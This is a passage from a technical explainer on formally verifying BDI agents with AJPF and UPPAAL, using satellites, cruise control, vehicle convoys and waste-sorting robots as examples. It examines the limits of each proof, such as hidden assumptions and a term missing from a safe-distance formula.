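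Some restrictions on the inputs are safer than others. Using one name for every plan loses nothing, since the agent never inspects the name. Checking only the middle position is probably fine too, because the agent's plans use a variable for the position and treat only "none" specially. A result for the middle should therefore carry over to the left, although no AJPF run has confirmed this. Leaving out broken(y) and broken(z) is riskier, because two faults together can cause trouble that neither causes alone. Property (21) requires recovery but allows for a fault in only one thruster, and property (18), which allows for several faults, doesn't require recovery. None of the paper's satellite results shows that the agent recovers when two thrusters fail.

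### From "believes it found" to "found"

All of these properties end in a belief. For the satellite, Dennis and colleagues name the missing step, which is a separate proof that whenever the agent believes it is holding the middle position, it really is there. They don't carry it out. They do for the search robot, using the assumptions given earlier about its sensors (correct_sensors in the paper), its movement (correct_movement) and a person who stays in one square. The target is

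found_human ≡ **B** human ∧ the robot and the person are in the same square

The environment generates many searches that make no physical sense. The robot may see a person in the top left corner, then another in the bottom right, or visit all nine squares and see nobody. The assumptions rule these out, and in every search that remains, the robot eventually finds the person. For the proof on the 3×3 grid, the team turned each statement into a yes/no proposition, such as ah00 for "the person is at (0,0)", and gave the theorem prover 28 of them.

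The half of correct_sensors that rules out missed people guarantees that a sighting happens, and the half that rules out false sightings guarantees that it is true. A sensor that gives false alarms but never misses anyone would still make the robot believe it had found a person, though possibly in the wrong place.

The deduction doesn't use all of correct_movement. It needs the robot to be where it believes it is, but it would still work if the robot were sometimes at a square without believing so. Even the necessary part is briefly false at each move, since the robot records its new position before it sets off. A weaker assumption is enough:

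□(**B** at(X,Y) ⇒ ◇ the robot is at (X,Y))

If the robot believes that it is at the person's square, it will eventually get there. The person will still be there, and the sensor will then report the sighting. Writing the assumptions as separate formulas allows this kind of repair without rerunning the model checker, because the result about the agent's beliefs stays the same.

Dennis and colleagues also doubt that anyone could guarantee that a satellite's plans always succeed. They would like probabilistic theorems. With illustrative numbers, such a theorem might state that if sensors are right and actions succeed 98 per cent of the time, then 97 per cent of the time the agent never believes that it has reached a bad state.

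### Assumptions that can hide a fault

The satellite assumptions have a weakness that the robot's don't. PlanExecutionSucceeds includes in_position(middle), which the agent records itself after perceiving close_to(middle), rather than a shared belief. The assumption therefore covers a line of the agent's own program as well as the satellite's behaviour.

If the programmer had forgotten that line, the agent would fly to the middle, learn that it was close, and never believe that it was in position. PlanExecutionSucceeds would be false in every execution where the agent had a plan carried out. Property (15) only concerns executions where its assumptions are true, so AJPF would report that the property holds, although the agent could never complete its task. If the assumption were about close_to(middle) instead, the faulty program should fail the check.

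NoIrreparableBreaks has the same problem, because the agent decides when to abort. In the published code, the agent considers a thruster repairable if it believes thruster_line(X,1), but the abstraction engine posts thruster_bank_line(X,B,L). The listing omits some of the agent's code, which may well connect the two. If nothing did, the agent would find no thruster repairable and would abort at every fault. Each such execution would violate NoIrreparableBreaks, and (21) would pass even though the agent never changed a fuel line.

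As a simple safeguard, the engineer can ask AJPF to prove, from the same assumptions, that thruster x never breaks. The proof should fail and produce an execution in which x breaks while the assumptions hold. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions have excluded the cases that the property was supposed to cover.

### Several agents

The formations also need a leader, an agent that assigns positions to four satellites. It controls no hardware and has no abstraction engine, so all its inputs are messages. The team found these by searching the satellites' programs for every message they can send. A satellite can report that it is maintaining its position or that it has aborted because of a thruster failure. The team left out the abort message for efficiency.

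They then proved that if every satellite eventually responds after receiving a position in the line, the leader eventually believes that the satellites have formed the line. This proof took 1,381 states and 18 minutes. The proof for a leader that forms a square and then a line took 3,333 states and over an hour. They also checked the satellite agent separately and showed that it reports success only if it believes it is maintaining its assigned position. Because the list of messages comes from the code of known agents, these results don't cover corrupted messages or an intruder that sends false ones.

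Checking agents separately keeps each search small, and the rescue example shows how to combine the results. The searcher works with a second robot that lifts rubble. The team proved that if the searcher believes it has found someone, it eventually sends the lifter a message, and that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. Assuming messages arrive, these results imply that once the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe the person is free. Proving this doesn't require a search through the combined states of both robots.

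In that version, the lifter concludes that the person is free once it has moved some rubble. Dennis and colleagues also tried a more careful lifter, which keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. Without an assumption about the rubble, they could prove only that this lifter eventually intends to free the person or believes that the person is free. This guarantee is weaker because the lifter's belief now depends on a sensor report that may never come.

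*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses a similar division of labour for an inspection robot. The contract for its Gwendolen agent is a list of guarantees in first-order logic, which the verifiers translate into AJPF's property language. The main input is a belief that a movement has ended, with one number for success and another for failure.

Someone still has to check that each formula expresses the requirement. According to the satellite paper, the leader never believes that it has assigned one satellite to two positions. The printed formula requires only that a satellite on the left is not also in the middle *and* on the right, so a satellite assigned to just the left and the middle would satisfy it. Replacing "and" with "or" would give the intended meaning. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating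 such formulas into plain language so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements. A faithful translation might well have revealed this error.

### Contradictory inputs

Because the environment sets each belief independently, it also produces combinations that seem impossible. In the team's cruise-control example, the agent may believe that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues call the environment an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and more. They add that this label is debatable here, since a faulty sensor could send such a contradiction.

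Extra inputs are a safe error when a requirement must hold in every execution. If the agent never accelerates without believing it is safe, even when it receives nonsense, then it also never does so when it receives sensible data. The extra inputs do enlarge the search and cause some false alarms, where an engineer has to work out whether a failure could ever occur. The timing rule and the restricted inputs, by contrast, leave out things that can happen, so the environment as a whole is not a true over-approximation, though its treatment of combinations is.

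The satellite code shows how contradictory beliefs could arise without a faulty sensor, which is a good reason not to dismiss contradictions too quickly. In the published listing, the layer calculates the satellite's distance to a position only while it has no belief that the satellite is close to that position. Once it has posted close_to(middle), it stops calculating that distance, so it never gets the negative result that would make it remove the belief. If the satellite then moves to the left of the formation, the layer adds close_to(left). Unless housekeeping code that the listing omits clears the old belief, the agent believes that it is close to both positions. The team's checks could not have revealed any resulting error, because they supplied only the middle position.

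An engineer who is sure that a contradiction cannot occur can exclude it in two ways. One is to add a formula to the property, such as "the driver never brakes and accelerates at once". This keeps the assumption visible but makes the property longer, which can enlarge the search. The other is to build the restriction into the environment, which makes the search smaller but means a reader has to find the assumption in Java code. Ferrando and Dennis later made this second approach more open with a dedicated language for describing the environment. Their software translates the description into a form that both the model checker and a monitor running alongside the agent can use.

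## Cruise control and vehicle convoys: predicates with a mathematical definition

Dennis and colleagues built the cruise-control agent to show how a proof about an agent's decisions can be combined with a proof about the cars' motion. The agent has a belief called "safe" with an exact mathematical definition. It should hold this belief when a certain inequality about the positions and speeds of two cars is true. Another team had already proved that cars whose controllers respect the inequality never collide.

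### An agent with four beliefs

The agent drives in one lane of a motorway, and its goal is to reach the speed limit. It receives four shared beliefs:

- safe: the car is a safe distance behind the car in front;
- at_speed_limit: the car has reached the speed limit;
- driver_accelerates: the driver is pressing the accelerator;
- driver_brakes: the driver is pressing the brake.

The program has one rule and seven plans. The rule lets the agent conclude can_accelerate when it believes safe and holds neither belief about the driver. These three plans matter most here:

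```
+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait;

-safe : {~B driver_brakes, ~B safe} ← perf(brake);

+driver_accelerates : {B safe, ~B driver_brakes, B driver_accelerates}
    ← perf(accelerate);
```

In the first plan, the agent requests acceleration from the abstraction engine, then waits before checking its goal again. The second plan makes the agent brake when it no longer believes `safe`, unless the driver is already braking. The third plan passes on the driver's acceleration, but only if the agent believes `safe`. If the abstraction engine reports that both pedals are pressed, the guard blocks this third plan and another plan applies the brakes.

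During the check, the verification environment could supply the four beliefs in any of their 16 combinations. AJPF established

□(**A** accelerate ⇒ **B** safe)

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The agent must believe `safe` before it may accelerate. If the abstraction layer never posts `safe`, the car can't accelerate. This is a better way to fail than in the satellites, where the agent assumed a thruster was working if `broken(x)` was missing. An outdated `safe` belief can still be dangerous, though, because the agent may accelerate after conditions have changed.

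The belief at_speed_limit has a much looser definition. The layer posts it when the speed is above the limit and removes it when the speed is below, so an agent that accelerates until it believes at_speed_limit ends up speeding slightly. This belief doesn't appear in the theorem, and AJPF had no reason to report an error.

### The distance formula

The definition of safe comes from a 2011 paper, *Adaptive Cruise Control*, in which Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that a model of automated motorway traffic is free of collisions. Their smallest case has two cars in one lane, a follower f and a leader l, with positions x and speeds v. Neither car can accelerate faster than A. In an emergency every car can brake with at least b, and no car can brake harder than B. A controller may take up to ε seconds to react. The follower may choose freely how to accelerate only if this inequality, called Safe_ε,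 is true:

```
x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A/2·ε² + ε·v_f)  <  x_l + v_l²/(2B)
```

The right-hand side is the point where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as any car can. The left-hand side is the point where the follower would stop in the worst case, in which it begins to accelerate at A just as the leader brakes and reacts only after ε seconds. In that time it travels ε·v_f + A/2·ε², and its speed rises to v_f + A·ε. It then brakes at b, covering another (v_f + A·ε)²/(2b) before it stops. Expanding the square and adding the two distances gives the expression in the formula.

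Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 5, B = 8 and A = 2 m/s², and a reaction time of half a second.

| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Follower's braking distance from 30 m/s, 900/10 | 90 m |
| Allowance for the reaction time, 1.4 × (0.25 + 15) | 21.35 m |
| Leader's braking distance, 900/16, subtracted | 56.25 m |
| Gap needed | 55.1 m |

Most of this gap (33.75 m of it) comes from the assumption that the car in front may have much better brakes. If ε were a full second, the cars would need a gap of 77.15 m. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) examined this effect with a model of wireless communication. A car that allows more time for an update is more likely to receive it, but must accelerate less to stay safe.

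The controller in the 2011 model has three options. It may always brake with a force between b and B. If Safe_ε is true, it may choose any acceleration within the physical limits. If the car is standing still, it may stay where it is. A moving car therefore has to brake whenever Safe_ε is false.

To prove that these rules prevent collisions, Loos and colleagues used an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step of the system can make false. The invariant is that the follower is behind the leader and would stay behind it if both braked at once, the follower at b and the leader at B. In the example, this requires a gap of more than 33.75 m.

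When Safe_ε is true, the extra distance keeps the invariant true for the next ε seconds, whatever either car does. When it is false, the follower brakes with at least b, so its stopping point, x_f + v_f²/(2b), can't move forward. The leader's stopping point can't move backward, because the leader can't brake harder than B. The follower's stopping point therefore stays behind the leader's, and the cars don't touch. Loos and colleagues checked the proof in KeYmaera, then extended the result to any number of cars and lanes.

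Their model assumes that every car receives accurate information within ε seconds, knows which car is directly ahead, and drives on a straight road. It also assumes that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once. They leave sensor inaccuracy and curved lanes to future work, so even this proof about physics depends on assumptions about sensors.

### A missing term

The printed definition of Safe_ε in Dennis and colleagues' paper omits the term ε·v_f, the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it reacts. Without this term, the reaction allowance in the example shrinks from 21.35 m to 0.35 m, and the gap shrinks from 55.1 m to 34.1 m.

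The shorter formula accepts a gap of 40 m. If the follower accelerates while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², half a second later the follower has travelled 15.25 m and is moving at 31 m/s. It needs another 96.1 m to stop, or 111.35 m in all, but the rear of the stopped leader is only 96.25 m from where the follower began. The follower hits the leader at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

The missing term was probably lost in copying, since the formula still has brackets that now enclose a single term. The software that calculated safe in the team's tests may well have used the full version. It was a simple Java simulation of the two cars, and it sent the result to the abstraction engine, which only passed it on. Dennis and colleagues note that the engine could have done the calculation itself, but they preferred to stay close to the original model, where it is central.

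Either way, the agent's theorem stays the same, just as the satellite proofs didn't depend on the pressure threshold. It would still hold if the required gap were 1 m, or if a language model judged the distance from a camera image. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume safe is "calculated correctly". That assumption matters because, in the worked example, an error in one term leads to a crash despite the proof of collision freedom, without changing anything that the model checker examines.

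### What the two proofs have to share

Loos and colleagues showed that if a controller chooses only permitted accelerations, the cars don't collide. Verification with AJPF showed that the agent, which also tries to reach the speed limit and responds to a driver, accelerates only when it believes `safe`. So if the agent believes `safe` only when `Safe_ε` is true, it never accelerates when the physical model forbids it.

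This covers the rule about accelerating, but the physical proof also needs the rule about braking. An agent that does nothing satisfies □(**A** accelerate ⇒ **B** safe). In the example with a 40 m gap, doing nothing is too dangerous because a follower that holds 30 m/s for half a second before it brakes needs 48.75 m.

The printed program can get into this position because its braking plan reacts to the *removal* of safe. Suppose a driver switches the system on at 30 m/s, 40 m behind another car. Safe_ε is false, so the layer has never posted safe and can't remove it. The agent gives no command while it waits until it can accelerate, even as the gap closes.

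Something similar happens if the driver touches the brake just before safe disappears. The agent leaves the braking to the driver, and no plan reacts when the driver releases the brake. The driver may also have braked more gently than b, since the layer passes on the driver's braking value. The theorem still holds in all these cases. Dennis and colleagues write that the agent adheres to the constraints of the physical model, but the property they checked supports this only for acceleration.

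A second property would find the first problem:

□(¬**B** safe ⇒ ◇(**A** brake ∨ **B** safe))

It requires that an agent without the belief safe eventually either brakes or regains the belief. The printed program should fail this check, because the environment can fail to supply safe from the start. "Eventually" is still too weak for the physical proof, which allows ε seconds in total for measuring the distance, posting the belief, choosing a plan and operating the brakes. AJPF has no clock, so someone has to measure this delay separately and check that it is no longer than ε.

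### Changing lanes

A second version of the agent follows the British Highway Code, keeping to the left and overtaking on the right. It receives seven shared beliefs, including safe_left, safe_right and car_ahead_in_lane. The layer posts car_ahead_in_lane when a car is less than 200 yards ahead. Dennis and colleagues intended the agent to receive this belief before it has to brake for a slower car, but AJPF checked the agent with beliefs arriving in any order. AJPF proved that the agent moves right only if it believes safe_right, and left only if it believes safe_left.

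In the model by Loos and colleagues, a lane change is safe only if it leaves a safe gap between the car and its new leader, and another between the car and the one behind it. With the earlier numbers and all cars at 30 m/s, each gap has to exceed 33.75 m, so the space in the new lane has to be more than 67.5 m plus the length of the car. If the belief safe_right took account only of the car in front, the agent's theorem would still be true, but the physical argument would fail. The published code doesn't show whether safe_right covers both gaps, because the layer takes the judgement about the other lane as an input.

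The physical model also makes lane changes slightly easier than they are in reality. In each cycle, cars first appear in a lane or disappear from it, then every controller makes a new decision, and then time passes. When a car enters a lane, the driver or controller of the car behind it therefore reacts immediately, without the usual delay of up to ε. If that car were 40 m behind, accelerating, and took half a second to react, it would be in the same situation as in the crash described above.

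### Joining a convoy

Cars that travel as a convoy, or platoon, have to coordinate such manoeuvres by radio. A human drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically, with software controlling both speed and steering. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, gave each vehicle a Gwendolen agent and an abstraction engine, and verified how vehicles join and leave. A vehicle that wants to join in front of vehicle X goes through these steps:

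1. It sends a request to the leader of the convoy.
2. If the convoy has room for another vehicle, the leader tells X to fall back. When X reports a gap of about 17 m, the leader sends its agreement.
3. The human driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
4. The vehicle switches on automatic speed control and approaches the one in front.
5. Once it is less than 20 m away, it switches on automatic steering and notifies the leader.
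6. The leader tells X to close up to the normal spacing of about 5 m, then confirms that the vehicle has joined.

A vehicle that joins at the rear needs no gap, so the leader can agree at once. The leader refuses to let one vehicle join while another leaves. If a vehicle drops back to leave while the one behind it drops back to admit another, the convoy may end up with a very long gap, or may close the gap while a vehicle is moving into it (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017, the journal version of the paper, with the same title).

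The agent's plans use beliefs such as join_agreement, changed_lane and joining_distance to track the steps. Each plan has a guard that lists which steps are done and which are still missing. This makes the program fairly robust, because the agent can go back to an earlier plan. For example, if the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the agent returns control of speed and steering to the driver and asks the leader again.

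Joining_distance is a predicate with a simple threshold of 20 m. It matters mainly for vehicles that join at the rear. It excludes very little when a vehicle joins in the middle, because a vehicle that has just entered a 17 m gap is already closer than 20 m.

### What the agent never does

With AJPF, Kamali and colleagues checked properties of the joining vehicle's agent, most of which rule out an action unless the agent holds a certain belief:

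| If the agent never believes that … | … it never |
|---|---|
| the leader has agreed to its joining | starts to change lane |
| the leader has agreed to its joining | switches on automatic speed control |
| it has changed lane | switches on automatic speed control |
| it is close enough to the vehicle in front | switches on automatic steering |
| the leader has agreed to its leaving | switches off automatic speed control |

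They also proved that the agent makes progress. If it asks to join, eventually receives the agreement and isn't yet in the right lane, it eventually starts to change lanes. Verifying the agent took around 12 hours.

The word "never" in the first column doesn't capture the required order of events. The vehicle must not change lane *until* it has the leader's agreement, which Kamali and colleagues also write as a formula. If the agent changes lane first and receives the agreement ten seconds later, it violates this requirement but satisfies the first row of the table, because the agreement does arrive.

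The weaker form can still be enough, because the agent can't know whether the leader will reply. An agent willing to change lane before it believes the leader has agreed would also do so in an execution where the leader never replies, and AJPF would find that violation of the first row. This works only if the stand-in for the leader can stay silent forever. If it always answers eventually, the condition "never believes that the leader has agreed" is never true, and any agent passes.

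The 2016 paper describes AJPF as exploring all possible combinations of shared beliefs and messages. In the 2017 version, Kamali and colleagues call this infeasible and use two automata that produce only combinations that make sense for a real vehicle and its communications. The proof therefore covers only the inputs those automata can produce. If a lane sensor reports changed_lane while the vehicle is still between lanes, for instance, the proof covers that case only if someone put it into the automaton.

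The last row of the table depends on the leader as well. According to the safety requirements, a departing vehicle must not switch off automatic control until it has dropped back far enough. The AJPF property requires only the leader's agreement, which Kamali and colleagues justify by saying that the leader agrees only after the vehicle has reported its increased distance. But in their description of the leaving procedure, the leader agrees first and the vehicle increases its distance afterwards. If the leader's program followed that description, the property would no longer imply the safety requirement.

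### What happens within how many seconds

A convoy also has requirements about time, and AJPF was too slow to check several agents together. Kamali and colleagues therefore modelled the convoy as timed automata and checked it with the model checker UPPAAL. A timed automaton is a finite state machine with clocks that limit how long it may stay in a state and when it may move to another. For example, the automaton for a vehicle takes 15 to 25 seconds to change lane. The researchers based the durations on engineers' findings.

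The model contains a leader and three followers, and the leader handles one request at a time. UPPAAL established that:

- when a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, vehicle X has already made room;
- a request to join in front of X always leads X to increase its distance;
- after a request to join, the leader eventually tells X to close up again, unless the new vehicle is the last in the convoy;
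- a vehicle that completes joining does so within 50 to 90 seconds;
- a vehicle that completes leaving does so within 30 to 50 seconds.

These checks took less than 3 seconds, compared with about 12 hours in AJPF, because the model leaves out so much detail. It has no beliefs, goals or plans, and it doesn't represent distances, so "made room" is a variable that becomes true when a timed step ends.

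The model assumes that vehicles always adjust their distances in time, but it allows the human driver to take too long to change lanes. If the leader receives no confirmation by its deadline, it tells vehicle X to close up anyway, so a slow driver may be steering into a shrinking gap. The protocol relies on vehicle X's distance control to prevent a collision, and Kamali and colleagues explicitly leave the verification of such controllers to control engineers.

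### Combining beliefs and seconds

The researchers wanted one result about the whole system. For two vehicles, let V₁ and V₂ be timed automata for the vehicles and their surroundings, A₁ and A₂ the agents, and Comms the communication between them. A prime marks a simplified version. V′ and Comms′ have no clocks, and A′ has no beliefs or intentions, only the agent's inputs and outputs. The properties about beliefs are φₐ, and those about time are φₜ. The theorem, in the same form as the rules for the satellite, is:

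```
V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms′               satisfies φₐ      (AJPF)
V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms′               satisfies φₐ      (AJPF)
V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂     satisfies φₜ      (UPPAAL)
──────────────────────────────────────────────────
V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂       satisfies φₐ and φₜ
```

The sign ∥ means that the components run in parallel. The argument for φₐ is that removing the clocks only adds possible executions, since "the message arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "the message arrives eventually". As with the extra inputs in the satellite checks, a property that is true with the extra executions is also true without them. The argument for φₜ is that the agents contain no delays, so replacing an agent with its inputs and outputs leaves the timing unchanged.

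This separation restricts which requirements the theorem can cover. A requirement may combine a statement about time with one about beliefs, as in "the vehicle finishes within 5 seconds, and agent x believes that it has started", but it can't nest one inside the other, as in "within 5 seconds, agent x believes that it has started". The cruise-control agent's missing property, that it brakes within ε seconds of losing the belief safe, is close to the nested kind because its time limit runs from a change in belief. An engineer could treat the removal of safe as an input message and braking as an output, and check the delay between them in UPPAAL.

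The theorem also requires A′ to match the real program. In 2016, Kamali and colleagues wrote the UPPAAL automata by hand, then extracted formulas about the order of events and checked these on the agent's code with AJPF. This is a sensible test of the match, but it covers only what the chosen formulas express. The 2017 version describes an algorithm that generates the automaton from the agent model, so the match depends less on the modeller's care.

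The cruise-control proof checks that distances are safe in ordinary traffic, but neither tool checks this for the convoy. The cruise-control formula can't simply be applied to the convoy, whose normal spacing is 5 m. With the brakes in the earlier example, a car at 30 m/s would need 33.75 m even if it reacted instantly. If all vehicles braked equally hard at 5 m/s², Safe_ε would allow 5 m at that speed only with a reaction time of about 0.12 seconds or less. The convoy depends on vehicles that exchange data constantly and brake almost together. The later *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds space to the decisions and timing that Kamali and colleagues had covered.

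The same agent code controls the vehicles in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers, so the AJPF results apply to a program that runs. But that program lacks two procedures for delayed radio messages, one to keep the convoy safe during a delay from which it can recover and one to dissolve the convoy if it can't recover. Including them increased the number of states so much that AJPF could no longer verify any property, so Kamali and colleagues left them out of the verified code.

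## A robot arm and LEGO rovers: what practice changed (2013–2016)

The abstraction engine has to keep up with the sensors on a working machine, but its speed doesn't affect a proof, because a small program replaces it during model checking. Between 2013 and 2016, Dennis and Fisher's group used the design for spacecraft in an asteroid field, a robot arm, the vehicle convoys and a school activity with LEGO robots. This experience led them to simplify the formal rules and to stop requiring the engine to be an agent.

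### Spacecraft in an asteroid field

In the asteroid system, published in 2013, four simulated spacecraft catalogue the asteroids in a field and identify what they are made of. The spacecraft start out knowing the positions of only a few asteroids, and one asteroid can hide another. Some measurements need two spacecraft at once. An uncharted asteroid or a burst of particles from the Sun may force a spacecraft to drop its current goal and take evasive action.

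The abstraction engine here handles more kinds of data than the one in the satellites. Besides pressures, voltages and valve states, it receives the controller's commands and the spacecraft's measured response. A difference between the two can reveal a failing controller even if each looks normal on its own. Some beliefs are predictions, for example that a collision with a certain asteroid is about 300 seconds away.

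The team wrote this layer in Gwendolen, but to make it fast enough, they had to let perceptions skip the step that turns them into tasks. The group had begun to doubt in 2010 that a BDI language suited abstraction engines. Partly because of this speed problem, the team now advised against using one.

### A robot arm that sorts waste

In 2016, Dennis and colleagues reported on a robot arm that sorts a tray of mixed items, either for recycling or as nuclear waste. Its parts communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs publish messages on named channels, called topics, and subscribe to the topics they need. Sorting takes five steps:

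1. A vision system identifies the items on the tray and publishes their types and locations.
2. The abstraction engine reads this topic and tells the reasoning engine only which types of object are there.
3. The reasoning engine decides where each should go, such as plant matter to compost, paper to recycling and bricks to landfill.
4. The abstraction engine adds the location back to the decision and publishes the result on another topic, which the arm's control system reads.
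5. The control system publishes what it is doing, so that the reasoning engine can wait for the arm to finish before it sends another instruction.

The agent's program contains no coordinates, so it doesn't have to change if the items lie somewhere else. But a type can't distinguish two sheets of paper, so if the agent orders the arm to move paper, the layer has to pick a sheet. The 2016 paper doesn't explain how. The choice hardly matters if the items lie side by side, but if one sheet is under a brick, it affects the order of work, and a proof about the agent would not cover it.

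The types come from a classifier. For the vision system, Dennis and colleagues cite work by Shaukat and colleagues, also from 2016, on recognising nuclear waste. That program separates an object from the table by its brightness in a greyscale image and describes its shape with numbers that stay the same if the object is turned or appears larger. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then assigns the object to a class.

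Its accuracy was about 98 per cent, according to the review *Computer Vision for Low-Level Nuclear Waste Sorting* (2025). The data contained 86,400 objects in eight classes, including two types of bolt, a disc ring and a nut. The classes didn't include plants, paper or bricks, so this figure isn't the accuracy of the system that sorted the tray. Dennis and colleagues give no figure for that system.

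The review also covers two later classifiers that sort waste by material, which is closer to what the tray requires. The last column below is a calculation for a tray of 20 items, assuming independent errors.

| What the classifier distinguishes | Reported accuracy | Chance of at least one error on the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of metal part, such as bolts and rings | about 98% | 33% |
| Materials such as rubber, cotton and paper, one object at a time | 99.67% | 6% |
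| Materials such as glass, metal and paper, three networks combined | 91.58% | 83% |

These figures come from different sets of images, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that a method with respectable accuracy per item can still make an error on many trays.

As with the rescue robot's detector, even with the best of these figures it would be false to assume that perception is always correct. A proof that the agent composts only what it believes to be plant matter would still hold if the agent mistook a plastic fern for a real one and the arm composted it.

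This predicate also differs from those in the satellites and cars because nobody wrote its definition. The random forest derived its criterion for a type-A bolt from labelled examples, so an engineer has to judge it mainly by testing. With the earlier predicates, an engineer can find the pressure limit for broken(x) in the code and compare the calculation of `safe` with the published inequality.

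Tests on known objects also show little about how a classifier handles unfamiliar ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out in *A Novel Weakly-supervised approach for RGB-D-based Nuclear Waste Object Detection and Categorization* (2019) that the earlier classifier recognises specific objects rather than general categories. A random forest normally gives every object one of the labels it has learned. Unless someone adds a way to reject unfamiliar objects, it may label a glove on the tray as a bolt, and the agent would then receive the wrong label.

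### Opening a canister

The group gave the arm a second task, lifting a canister onto a support and cutting it open so that the contents can be sorted. *Autonomous Nuclear Waste Management* (Aitken, Shaukat and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory version that uses laser pointers instead of cutting tools.

Its vision system uses a depth camera. The software finds the flat surface of the table and removes it from the data, groups the remaining points into clusters, and tries to fit a cylinder to each cluster. Anything that fits closely enough counts as a canister, so a piece of pipe would presumably pass too. This criterion is easier to inspect than a random forest because an engineer can look up how close the fit must be. The article gives no success rate.

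After a cut, the agent compares the information from the vision system with what it expected. If they differ, it concludes the cut has failed and tells the arm to try again with a different tool. A camera error would have the same effect as a broken cutter, so the agent might give up a tool that works. Aitken and colleagues say such an agent could also switch cameras if one gives errors, but their demonstrator only changes tools.

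### LEGO rovers and a slow layer

The LEGO rovers introduce schoolchildren to robots controlled by an agent. A child first steers a robot by remote control and imagines it is exploring another planet. A volunteer explains the sensors and shows how simple thresholds turn their readings into beliefs such as obstacle or path. The child then uses a screen to set rules for what the robot should do when an obstacle appears or disappears.

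In the first version, both the abstraction engine and the reasoning engine were EASS agents. The activity worked well, but the robot sometimes responded late to a rule, and the Bluetooth connection couldn't account for all the delay. The team investigated and concluded that an agent was too heavyweight, even when it only processed sensor data.

The extra work is easy to see in a small example, with an invented threshold of 40 cm. As an agent, the layer needs two plans:

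```
+distance(D) : { ~B obstacle, D < 40 } ← +Σ obstacle;

+distance(D) : { B obstacle, 40 < D } ← −Σ obstacle;
```

For each reading, the interpreter has to store the distance as a belief, look for plans with a matching trigger, fill in D, and check the guards against the other beliefs. If a plan applies, the interpreter adds its body to an intention and executes it. An ordinary Java program can do the same job with one comparison:

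```
if (distance < 40) add("obstacle"); else remove("obstacle");
```

For the second version, the team kept the reasoning engine as an agent but replaced the agent-based layer with a Java class that read the two sensors and translated the agent's decisions into commands. Feedback from teachers and demonstrators suggested that the lag had gone and that the activity was better for the children.

This is plausible but fairly weak evidence about the cause, because the second version also used a newer LEGO robot and ran on Android tablets instead of laptops, and Dennis and colleagues report no response times for either version. The diagnosis does fit the asteroid team's experience with perceptions. Some layers can still use Gwendolen, though. The layer for the canister arm was still a Gwendolen program in 2018, and a canister on a table needs far less frequent updates than a moving robot.

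### Channels instead of engines

None of the systems in the 2016 paper had a continuous engine. The physical engine was not a single unit either. In the robot arm, it consisted of a vision system and a control system that also exchanged messages directly while the arm moved an object. Dennis and colleagues therefore revised the rules that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had published in 2010. The system is now the tuple

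⟨Δ, Π, A, R, Σ, Γ⟩

A and R are still the abstraction and reasoning engines, Σ the shared beliefs and Γ the actions the agent wants. Δ is now a set of input channels, such as one per sensor, and Π is a set of output channels. The rules no longer describe what is at the other end of a channel. They don't require the layer to put data into logical form, so a Java class can work with the number 50 without turning it into distance(50).

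The continuous engine Ω and the set of queries Q are gone. If the agent needs a calculation, the layer sends a request on an output channel and later reads the answer from an input channel. This is simpler, but the two engines now have to match answers to requests themselves. If an agent requests two paths and the answers carry no labels, the agent may follow the wrong path.

The revised paper lists ten rules of interaction, compared with sixteen in 2010. The biggest change is to the way an action leaves the agent. The old rule treated the translation of a command and its effect on the machine as one step. There are now two rules, the first for reading the command:

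```
γ ∈ Γ      A —readC(γ)→ A′
─────────────────────────────────────
⟨…, A, …, Γ⟩  →  ⟨…, A′, …, Γ \ {γ}⟩
```

If the agent has requested the action γ and the layer reads it, the layer changes from A to A′ and the request leaves Γ. The layer can then work on the request internally before it publishes anything. The second rule covers publishing:

```
π ∈ Π      A —run(γ,π)→ A′      π —pub(γ)→ π′
───────────────────────────────────────────────
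⟨…, Π, A, …⟩  →  ⟨…, Π{π/π′}, A′, …⟩
```

Here γ is a command that the layer has produced, and π is the channel on which the layer publishes it. The expression Π{π/π′} means that π changes to π′ and the other output channels stay the same.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the rules with a rover that has to turn right. For the example they assume that the layer is still an agent, with its own beliefs and a stack of commands to carry out:

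1. The reasoning engine has placed turn_right in Γ.
2. The layer reads the request and stores it as the belief do(turn_right). The request disappears from Γ.
3. The layer's plans translate the turn into two commands and put them on the stack. One makes the right wheel go backwards, right.back(), and the other makes the left wheel go forwards, left.forward().
4. The layer publishes right.back() on the channel called pilot, which sends commands to the robot over Bluetooth. A second output channel, for the screen, still contains its earlier message about an obstacle.
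5. The layer publishes left.forward() on the same channel, which completes the request.

Between steps 4 and 5, the robot may have a command for one wheel but not yet for the other. The 2010 rule left out this intermediate state. The new rules include it, and they allow other events to happen between the two steps, such as the arrival of a sensor reading. They model a command only as far as the channel, so publishing right.back() doesn't imply that the wheel has turned. The layer can get that information only from an input channel.

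A third rule covers input. In the paper's example, one channel contains a distance of 50 cm and another contains a colour reading from an almost black surface. When the layer reads the first channel, it adds the belief distance(50) and empties that channel, while the colour reading stays in the other. If the layer has to request data from a sensor, it does nothing else until the data arrives. If the data never arrived, the layer would stop, and the agent would keep whatever shared beliefs it had.

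### What a Java layer gives up

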